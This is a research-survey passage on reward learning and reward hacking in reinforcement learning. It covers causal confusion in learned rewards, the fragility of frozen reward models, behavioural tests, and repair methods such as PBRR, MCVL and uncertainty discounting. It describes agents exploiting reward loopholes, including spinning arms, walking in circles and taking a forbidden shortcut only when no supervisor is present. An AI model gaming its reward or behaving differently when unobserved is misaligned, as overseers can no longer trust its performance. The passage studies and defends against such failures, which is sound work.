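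Both reward models fit the labels, so which one the fitting produces depends on the network's starting values and on which functions it learns most easily. If the result is the model that rewards leaning left, reinforcement learning will train the policy to tip the pole to the left, because that earns more than balancing it. The policy then moves into the situations that no label covers.

This last step makes the problem worse than an ordinary prediction error. A reward model will overestimate the reward in some unfamiliar situations and underestimate it in others. Training steers the policy towards the overestimates and away from the underestimates, so even a rare overestimate can determine the final behaviour if the agent finds it.

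### Relying on the wrong feature

Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the behaviour people preferred. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks. A robot arm has to touch a target in Reacher, bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth in Feeding, and scratch a spot on a person's arm in Itch Scratching.

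The researchers recorded an expert policy while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, so the recordings ranged from good to bad behaviour. A scripted teacher used the true reward to label which recording in each pair was better. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs. Accuracy is the share of new pairs that the reward model ranked correctly after training on the largest set of labels.

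| Task | Accuracy | Success with 780 labels | Success with 7,140 | Success with 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More labels helped a great deal in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. In Reacher, the true return was lower with the largest set of labels (−42.7) than with the smallest (−13.3), although the success rate rose slightly.

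In all three tasks, the failed policy earned a higher return under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In Reacher, the failed policy earned 45.0 and the other earned 3.4. The agents had done well at maximising the reward they were given, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. In the recordings, high joint speeds coincided slightly more often with high rewards, and the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. At the recorded speeds, this bonus rarely changed which of two clips the model scored higher. But the agent could spin far faster than any recorded arm, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed everything else in the learned reward.

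In Feeding, the mistake was the same as with the leaning pole. The spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

Of two reward models trained on different amounts of data, the one that ranked 99.5 per cent of new pairs correctly led to worse behaviour than the one that ranked 98.5 per cent correctly. The new pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training data, so high accuracy on them did not show whether the learned reward would lead to good behaviour.

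Tien and colleagues also varied the reward model's inputs. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the motors, but the model also received the joint angles and speeds. Removing these irrelevant features greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed.

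Removing relevant information was worse. In a separate set of Feeding runs, policies succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe what happened to the food, and 4 per cent when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though the policy couldn't observe the food. So an agent may not need to observe everything that matters, as long as its reward reflects those things.

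When the scripted teacher followed the Bradley-Terry formula, just under 3 per cent of its labels were wrong, but these errors made the resulting policies much worse. Adding more labels from this teacher seemed to lower performance further. In the theory, an error-prone teacher is an advantage only with unlimited data, and even 52,326 labels were evidently too few to benefit from it.

A comparison of reward functions in the Feeding task supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers measured the distance between rewards with a method developed by Gleave and colleagues, which is unaffected by scale and potential shaping. On the recorded behaviour, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On behaviour that arose during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

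The Half-Cheetah was a partial exception. With 780 labels, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it above one trained on the true reward. With 7,140 labels it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better one clearly higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the model receives directly. The policy trained with the largest set of labels still performed badly, but because of the reinforcement learning rather than the learned reward. Results from the Half-Cheetah may therefore make reward learning look easier than it is for tasks that depend on several features.

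More labels can't help a reward model learn which of two features matters if the two always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons in which a simulated robot arm handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The scripted teacher always preferred the larger cube, which in the picking task was always red. The model ranked 98 per cent of new pairs correctly with these colours but only 54 per cent after the researchers swapped them. With camera images as input, its accuracy fell from 83 to 17 per cent, far below chance, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

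Training one model on two tasks, with the larger cube red in one and blue in the other, raised the figure only from 54 to 60 per cent. Increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 improved such a model only marginally. A written reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger", helped more when the training method used it.

### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

Preference learning usually trains the reward model and the policy together, so the policy can end up behaving well even if the final reward model would be useless for training a new policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward model and training a new policy on it.

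The experiment used the Half-Cheetah and 2,000 scripted comparisons, collected in 50 equal rounds. The original policy trained for a total of one million to eight million steps, depending on the run. The experiment included ten runs at each length, with five new policies trained on each frozen reward. Training the original policy for longer improved it but made the new policies worse.

The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so the likely cause is the content of the clips. In the eight-million-step training runs, the policy trained for 160,000 steps between rounds of comparisons, compared with 20,000 in the shortest ones. It therefore ran well after only a few rounds of 40 comparisons each, and most of the labels then compared one clip of good running with another. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to make fine distinctions among these clips but learned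 little about how a stumbling robot turns into a running one. A new policy starts by stumbling, so it begins with behavior on which the reward model had the least data.

The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by adding clips of bad running to the longer runs. They also found that longer training had no similar effect in a small grid environment.

The effect of missing labels is clearer in another grid, which has two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, and the labels contained little information about the outer room. By chance, some reward models assigned high rewards to places in the outer room. Some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

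When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original one. This is consistent with the high rewards in the outer room being chance errors in fitting the original model. If the five models' errors were independent, averaging would reduce their typical size by more than half. Averaging would not remove an error that all five shared, such as a higher reward for red cubes when every large cube in the data was red.

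Gleave and colleagues had already found the same failure with rewards learned from demonstrations, in a task where a point moves around a wall to reach a goal. Policies trained alongside two such rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. New policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons did well, scoring −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 after the wall had moved. Comparisons may have an advantage over demonstrations because they can include bad behaviour as well as good.

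A designer who already has a good policy could discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that will only run in its training environment, but they object to calling the method reward learning in that case. They also point out that people may want to reuse a reward with a better algorithm or a different agent.

### A wrong reward that trained good policies

A reward model can also be wrong without doing harm. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square in one of two corners. They fitted the reward model directly to the true rewards for individual steps, which is easier than learning from comparisons.

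The reward model gave the right answers for the wrong reason. It had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible and 0 otherwise, which worked because the agent covers the goal square in the picture when it reaches the goal. When the researchers removed the goal from the picture, the model gave nearly a full point.

The researchers then put goals in both corners, so one was still visible when the agent reached the other. The learned reward for reaching a goal dropped from about 1 to about 0. But policies trained on the learned reward and on the true reward had almost identical returns in both versions of the grid. With two goals, the learned reward was slightly negative for every step that didn't reach a goal, so reaching one was still best.

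Michaud and colleagues describe a further change that they didn't test. If the grid contained an object that made all the goals disappear, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and the agent's true return would be zero.

They found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied most on the score on the screen. Christiano and colleagues had covered the score to prevent this. In Breakout, the displayed score changes one step after the agent earns the reward, so it didn't help the model predict the reward, and the model relied mostly on the ball. In both games, policies trained on the learned rewards scored much lower than those trained on the true rewards, with 712 against 1,746 in Seaquest and 142 against 360 in Breakout. The shortcut can't fully explain these results, since Breakout's reward model didn't use it.

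### Collecting feedback throughout training

If the learned reward starts to mislead when the policy moves beyond the labelled behaviour, the obvious remedy is to keep labelling during training. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this by collecting all the feedback at the start. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. The result was extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

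"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after the labelling stopped. An untrained Pong agent probably misses most balls and almost never scores, so early comparisons would teach the model that losing a point is bad but give it few examples to show that winning one is good. This would explain why the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them.

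Their remedy is to collect feedback throughout training. The reasoning is sound, because whenever the policy pursues an overestimated reward, it produces clips that can correct the overestimate. In the leaning-pole example, the policy would start tipping the pole to the left, the teacher would see clips of this and prefer the upright pole, and the next fit would rule out the faulty reward model.

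In practice the correction can fail. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues recorded the latest policy ten times, had the scripted teacher compare the recordings with each other and with older ones, and briefly continued training both the reward model and the policy. At the end, the reward model still ranked pairs accurately and the policy still performed badly. Perhaps the rounds were too short to correct a reward model that had already learned the wrong features. The result doesn't show that continuous feedback from the beginning would have failed too.

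Continuous feedback also comes from clips of the current policy, so it leaves gaps in the data on other behavior. McKinney and colleagues collected labels in every round, and their reward models still failed to train new policies. Choosing clips more carefully might fill some of the gaps, but not reliably. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

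The remedy also depends on the teacher having a preference. A scripted teacher that only checks whether the pole is up has no preference between a drifting cart and a parked one. Suppose an early reward model happens to favour movement to the right slightly, and the policy learns to drift. With enough labels, the reward model stops rewarding the drift, but it never learns to penalise it.

Christiano and colleagues found that ties were fairly common in Atari games, because both clips in a pair often earned nothing. They argue that ties still provide useful information as long as they aren't too common. This also applies to the drifting cart, where ties correctly indicate that the teacher doesn't care about drifting. The designer does care, but continuous feedback can only bring the learned reward closer to the teacher's.

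## Finding out which behaviour was learned, and repairing the reward

A cart-pole policy can score 500 whether the cart parks or drifts, so the designer has to measure something other than the score to find out which behaviour it learned. If the behaviour is unwanted, the designer can try to repair the reward, and researchers proposed several ways of doing this in 2025 and 2026.

### Tests that go beyond the score

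Suppose three policies all keep the pole up for 500 steps. The first lets the cart drift to the right at 0.2 metres per second. The second swings the cart across nearly the whole length of the track. The third keeps the cart within a centimetre of the centre but makes it shake constantly.

| Measurement | Drifting cart | Swinging cart | Trembling cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return in a standard episode | 500 | 500 | 500 |
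| The same, minus 0.1 points per metre from the centre at each step | 450 | About 450 | Almost 500 |
| Return in a 1,000-step episode | About 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Return when starting 0.9 metres right of the centre | About 375 | 500 | 500 |
| Largest distance from the centre | 2 metres | 2 metres | 1 centimetre |
| Changes of direction in ten seconds | None | Two | Hundreds |

The longer episode and the off-centre start both expose the drift, but they miss the swinging cart, which turns round in time.

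The second row is a hidden performance measure like the ones in Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses one of those grids, in which a short cut runs through a forbidden cell. The visible reward includes a penalty for taking the short cut only when a supervisor is present, which is in half the episodes. The hidden measure deducts the penalty whenever the agent takes the short cut, so an agent that takes it only when unsupervised has a good visible return but a poor hidden one.

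A hidden measure covers only what its author thought of, so the trembling cart gets nearly full marks. The measure also stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose between policies. A designer who trains a hundred policies and keeps the one with the best hidden score is optimising that score too.

Logging what the reward leaves out takes little extra work in a simulator, which already calculates every position, speed and foot contact. Knowing which measurements to check is harder, but comparing several training runs can help, even when the designer doesn't yet suspect a problem. If ten seeds all score 500 but the cart's final position varies from one end of the track to the other, the reward evidently doesn't control that position. The comparison fails if every run learns the same unwanted behaviour. A deliberate search such as DOMiNO can still show that the reward permits other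 behaviour, but it can't show which behaviour an existing policy has learned.

It is less obvious how to measure whether two policies behave alike. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight cart-pole policies with different seeds. Four scored 500 in tests and the others between 130 and 201. Liu took one that scored 500 and one that scored 131, collected 5,000 states from runs of each, and checked how often the two chose the same push. They agreed in 51.38 per cent of the states. Always guessing the more common push would have been right 51.32 per cent of the time, so the agreement was no better than chance.

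These two policies have very different scores, so they aren't a reward tie. We would learn more about ties by comparing the four policies that scored 500, though low agreement might not matter even among those. When the pole is nearly upright, a push to either side is harmless, so two policies could disagree half the time and still keep the cart in the same place. Policies that usually agree can also behave differently, since a slightly different response to the cart's speed could set one cart drifting. A designer who cares about the cart's position would therefore learn more from comparing positions than from comparing pushes.

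Liu also summarised each policy as a set of rules. Liu divided each of the four cart-pole readings into four ranges and recorded a rule wherever a policy pushed the same way at least 70 per cent of the time. The two policies had 77 situations in common and their rules agreed in all of them, although the policies themselves agreed only at chance level. Liu attributes this false agreement to the coarse ranges.

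The same study contains a real tie in Acrobot, where a motor has to swing the tip of a hanging two-part arm above a line. All eight policies scored −500, the lowest possible score. But when Liu compared two of them, their rules conflicted in 77 of the 98 situations they had in common. A policy that picked at random among the rules of all eight scored −187, while purely random actions scored about −499. The eight policies had therefore learned something useful that didn't show in their scores. The scoring method was partly responsible, because each policy always took its most probable action in the test, whereas the rules came from training, when each policy chose its actions with some randomness.

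Better evidence supports altering the starting states. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained a cart-pole policy that failed from only 226 of 100,000 random starts. Testing 100 random starts would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding no failure. Their method spreads tests evenly over the possible starts but tries the hardest first, which in cart-pole are those furthest from the centre and from rest. It found a failure after 63 tests on average, compared with 492 for random testing. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, it needed 70 tests, compared with 533 for random testing.

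Three rival methods that use the reward to choose the next test needed between 1,600 and 2,350 tests in cart-pole, far more than random testing. Lin and colleagues point out that every successful cart-pole run earns exactly the same reward, so these methods cannot use it to tell which successes were nearly failures. In Mountain Car, where a car earns more by climbing a hill sooner, one of these methods found a failure after 96 tests, while the researchers' own method took 444.

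A run fails these tests only if it fails under the task's own rules, so a cart that drifts but stays on the track passes. The search requires only a yes-or-no result from each run, so a tester could use it to look for drift by counting a run as a failure if the cart finishes more than half a metre from the centre.

Someone watching whole episodes doesn't have to choose a measurement beforehand and would notice the drifting and swinging carts within seconds. But a tremble of a few millimetres might not show up on video, and nobody can watch thousands of runs.

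### Correcting a written reward from comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a reward that someone has written and learns a correction to it. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few recordings of human drivers. In each round, the computer trains a policy on the current reward and records whole episodes of that policy and of the reference policy. A teacher says which episode in each pair is better. The computer then fits a neural network g so that

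corrected reward = written reward + g

agrees with the labels collected so far.

Two penalties limit the correction g. If the written reward already ranked a pair of episodes correctly, the first penalty pushes g towards zero on both. If it didn't, the second pushes g towards zero only on the better episode, so g mostly lowers the reward for the worse one. This suits written rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which is the usual fault in recorded cases of specification gaming. The penalties fade over successive rounds so that g can still correct the written reward if it has a different fault.

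The researchers tested PBRR on Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin tasks, and on a grid where an agent waters tomatoes and one square makes every tomato look watered. With three runs per task, PBRR ended up at least as good as every rival method and better than the reference policy on all four tasks. After two corrections, it was well ahead of the rivals on every task except traffic, where it matched one of them. It still matched or beat the rivals when the reference policy was a random, untrained network.

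McKinney and colleagues found that learned rewards often fail when used to train a second policy, but new policies trained on PBRR's corrected rewards with different seeds reliably performed well. Training for longer gave equal or better results in the traffic and COVID tasks, but eventually made performance worse in the insulin task. A repaired reward may therefore be reliable only under about as much optimisation as the repair involved.

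PBRR learns about the intended task from the teacher, which in these experiments was a program that used the true reward. The researchers say that enough labels from human experts would have cost too much. A person would also struggle to compare two insulin episodes by eye, because each has 5,760 steps.

The method can break a tie if the teacher has a preference. Suppose a drifting cart and a parked one both score 500 points, and the teacher prefers the parked one. The written reward failed to rank this pair correctly, so the fitting lowers the drifting cart's reward. Comparing whole episodes also makes the drift easy to see. But if the reference policy drifts in the same way as the trained one, the teacher never sees a parked cart.

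### Trusting uncertain rewards less

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the agent less willing to take actions whose value is in doubt. (This is separate from the discount factor.) Five networks estimate the value of each action, and three simulated people rate its reward. With the settings in the paper, the agent picks the action with the highest

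score = average estimated value ÷ (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the ratings)

where each spread is a standard deviation. An action with an estimated value of 6 and two spreads of 1 scores 2, so the agent prefers an action with a value of 4 and no spread.

In the main test, an agent on a 10 by 10 grid earns 10 points for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points per step. The agent also earns 4 points each time it visits one of three traps, although the designer wants it to avoid them. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited the traps 4,289.5 times on average and the cautious agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Another table in the paper lists 141 and 10 visits for the same grid, a similar reduction but with much lower counts.

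Avoiding traps is only part of the task, and the cautious agent must have missed the goal in some episodes, perhaps many. Its average reward was 1.23 points per episode, while an episode that reaches the goal earns at least 2, even if it takes all 80 steps.

The simulated people also made the problem easier. According to the appendix, each gives the true reward plus random noise, and the third is five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore marks the exact places the agent should avoid. This explains only part of the effect, because in a smaller test, an agent that used only the spread of its own value estimates visited traps 4 times, compared with 16.2 for the standard agent. Also using the people's disagreement reduced visits to about zero.

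The paper's results for two simulated robots are hard to interpret. Singha treats returns of 42 for the Hopper and 110 for the Walker as signs of stable movement, and counts much higher returns as exploits. In the standard Hopper task, a robot that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000. Unless Singha rescaled the rewards, a return of 42 suggests that the robot fell over almost immediately.

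When two policies earn the same reward, this method favours the one people agree about. That would help if everyone approved of a parked cart but disagreed about a drifting one. It would not break the tie if everyone agreed that both deserve one point per step.

### Rejecting experience that would change the agent's values

Opryshko and colleagues try to prevent the agent from learning an exploit. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), works with algorithms that store their experience and train on it repeatedly. MCVL first fits a reward model to experience that contains no exploits. When the reward for a new step differs noticeably from the model's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the step and one without it. It then runs both copies and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates. If the copy trained with the step scores lower,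 the agent discards the step.

The copies need a lot of training before comparing them is informative. Checking after a single update didn't reliably prevent exploits, because the policy had barely changed by then.

The researchers planted a bonus in each of three robot tasks:

| Robot | Planted bonus | When the robot receives it | Training time compared with the ordinary algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
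| Reacher | 50 points, once | The arm's tip stays in a small fixed area for 15 steps | 1.8 times |
| Ant | Ten times the contact force | Contact force exceeds 400 and forward speed exceeds 3.5 | 3.0 times |
| Half-Cheetah | One point per millimetre that the front tip is below zero height | The front tip is below −0.23 metres and speed exceeds 6 | 4.2 times |

The Reacher bonus represents a button that tampers with the reward, and the other two represent faulty sensors. Random movement rarely triggers any of the bonuses, so it could supply the exploit-free experience. Over ten seeds, agents trained with the ordinary algorithm pursued the bonuses, while those trained with MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained without bonuses.

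A simpler method worked equally well on all three robots. It stops updating the reward model once the exploit-free experience has been collected, then trains the agent on the model's predictions instead of the rewards it receives. This suggests that most of the protection came from learning the rewards before the exploit, and that comparing the two copies added little. The standard rewards for these robots are simple formulas of distance, speed and effort, which a network can probably learn from random movement. The simpler method failed badly in the grid with the absent supervisor, unlike MCVL.

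The planted bonuses were also easy to spot. An Ant that triggers the bonus receives at least 4,000 points for a step that would otherwise earn a few, so a reward model trained without the bonus will be far off in its prediction for that step. The researchers acknowledge that MCVL could miss an exploit like the one in CoastRunners, where the targets the boat circled also give points in ordinary play. The reward model would learn those points as normal and give the circling boat a high score.

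MCVL can't choose between behaviours that earn the same reward. Each step of the drifting cart earns one point, exactly as the model predicts, so MCVL stores the step without checking it. A check wouldn't help, because MCVL rejects a step only if learning from it lowers the score, and both carts have the same score.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true return is never off by more than ε, accepting a step can't lower the true return by more than 2ε. In cart-pole with the distance penalty as the true reward, an agent that estimates return from the standard reward alone overestimates the drifting cart's return by 50 points. The guarantee then allows a loss of 100 points, twice the loss from drifting.

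### Diagnosing rewards written by a language model

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a language model, rather than a person, write a reward function from a description of the task. They test the function in a short training run of 500 episodes. If the average reward is high but the agent rarely succeeds, the model receives an automatic warning about possible reward hacking. If the average reward and success rate are both low, it receives a warning that the extra rewards may be too weak. The model can revise its function up to three times before the full training run.

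Most of the tests used grid puzzles that give no reward until the agent finishes. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward function from the language model gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, an exploit nobody had planted, and succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. The table shows average success rates over ten seeds.

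| Task | Original reward | Model's first attempt | After diagnosis and revision | Terms written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

The large gains on the first two tasks came partly from general advice on common mistakes, which the revision prompt included and the first prompt lacked. When the researchers put the same advice in both prompts, the gains became much smaller. Across three language models and the two tasks, the average change from revision ranged from a drop of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Telling a model in advance how rewards go wrong may help as much as diagnosing its mistakes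 afterwards.

The warnings can also do harm. In a small test with three seeds, KeyCorridor success rose from 71 to 100 per cent when Wang and colleagues switched off the reward-hacking warning. On the Hopper and the Half-Cheetah, the warning was wrong every time, because those tasks have no definition of success and the recorded success rate was always zero, even when the reward was high. The language model responded by removing useful terms from its reward function. With the same training budget, a Hopper reached a return of 882 when trained on the standard reward and 525 when trained on the revised rewards.

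The warning system therefore depends on somebody writing a separate, reliable test of success. It can't distinguish between two policies that both pass the test. A one-legged Walker that covers the required distance would count as a success, and the language model would get no warning.

### Planted exploits and unknown ones

The four repairs require different kinds of knowledge about the intended task, and a designer may not be able to get that knowledge in the ways used in the experiments.

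| Repair | What it needs to know | Source in the experiments | Can it break a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from comparisons | Which of two episodes is better | A program with the true reward | Yes, if the teacher has a preference |
| Trusting uncertain rewards less | Where people disagree | Simulated people, one of them noisiest at the traps | Only if they disagree more about one of the tied policies |
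| Rejecting experience | What rewards looked like before the exploit | Random movement, or a grid without the loophole | No |
| Revising a language model's reward | Whether the agent succeeded | The environment's own test of success | Only if success rates differ |

Planting an exploit is a reasonable first test of a repair. The researchers know the true reward, so they can measure how much of the damage the repair undoes, and they can repeat the test many times. The results show that a method can work when its assumptions hold. They are much weaker evidence that it will find an unknown fault, because the person who plants the exploit usually also chooses the teacher, the exploit-free data or the pattern of uncertainty that the method relies on.

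PBRR has a somewhat stronger test than MCVL or Singha's method, because other researchers designed its faulty rewards. Still, those faults were well known by then, and the scripted teacher could see all of them. Wang and colleagues come closest to studying natural mistakes, because the language model made its errors without being told to. In a harder test, one group would write rewards in good faith, a second would repair them without seeing the true reward, and a third would judge the resulting behaviour.

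The true reward in such experiments can also be a proxy. Opryshko and colleagues measure the Half-Cheetah's true performance by its standard reward without the planted bonus. That reward has no term for posture, so a repaired policy could cartwheel along the track and still score very well.

### Adding a term by hand

A designer who already knows that the cart drifts may not need any of these methods. Subtracting 0.1 points per metre takes one line of code, no labels and hardly any extra computing, and anyone can read the line and argue about it. PBRR would need many comparisons to learn roughly the same penalty, and its network might learn a different one instead, such as a penalty for being on the right-hand side of the track.

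Human-written reward terms had mixed results in the grid puzzles. With them, the agent solved DoorKey-8×8 completely, doing slightly better than with the language model's revised rewards. In KeyCorridor it did far worse than with the revised rewards, and in FourRooms it did better without any added terms. The human-written terms were meant to help the agent learn, not to correct a faulty objective, but the FourRooms result shows that a sensible-looking bonus can make training worse.

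The main limitation is that the designer must already know about the problem, as Osei did with the hidden dirt. Fixing the trembling cart would take another penalty, on changes of direction, with its own weight and tests.

A term that corrects the objective also has no safe form. A shaping bonus that cancels out over an episode is safe only because it favours no policy, so it can't break a tie between two policies. Any term that breaks the tie has to change what the agent is rewarded for, and its weight sets how much drift counts the same as dropping the pole early. At 0.1 points per metre, a cart that drifts for the whole episode scores 450 points, the same as a cart that stays at the centre and drops its pole 50 steps early. The designer has to decide whether those two outcomes are equally good.
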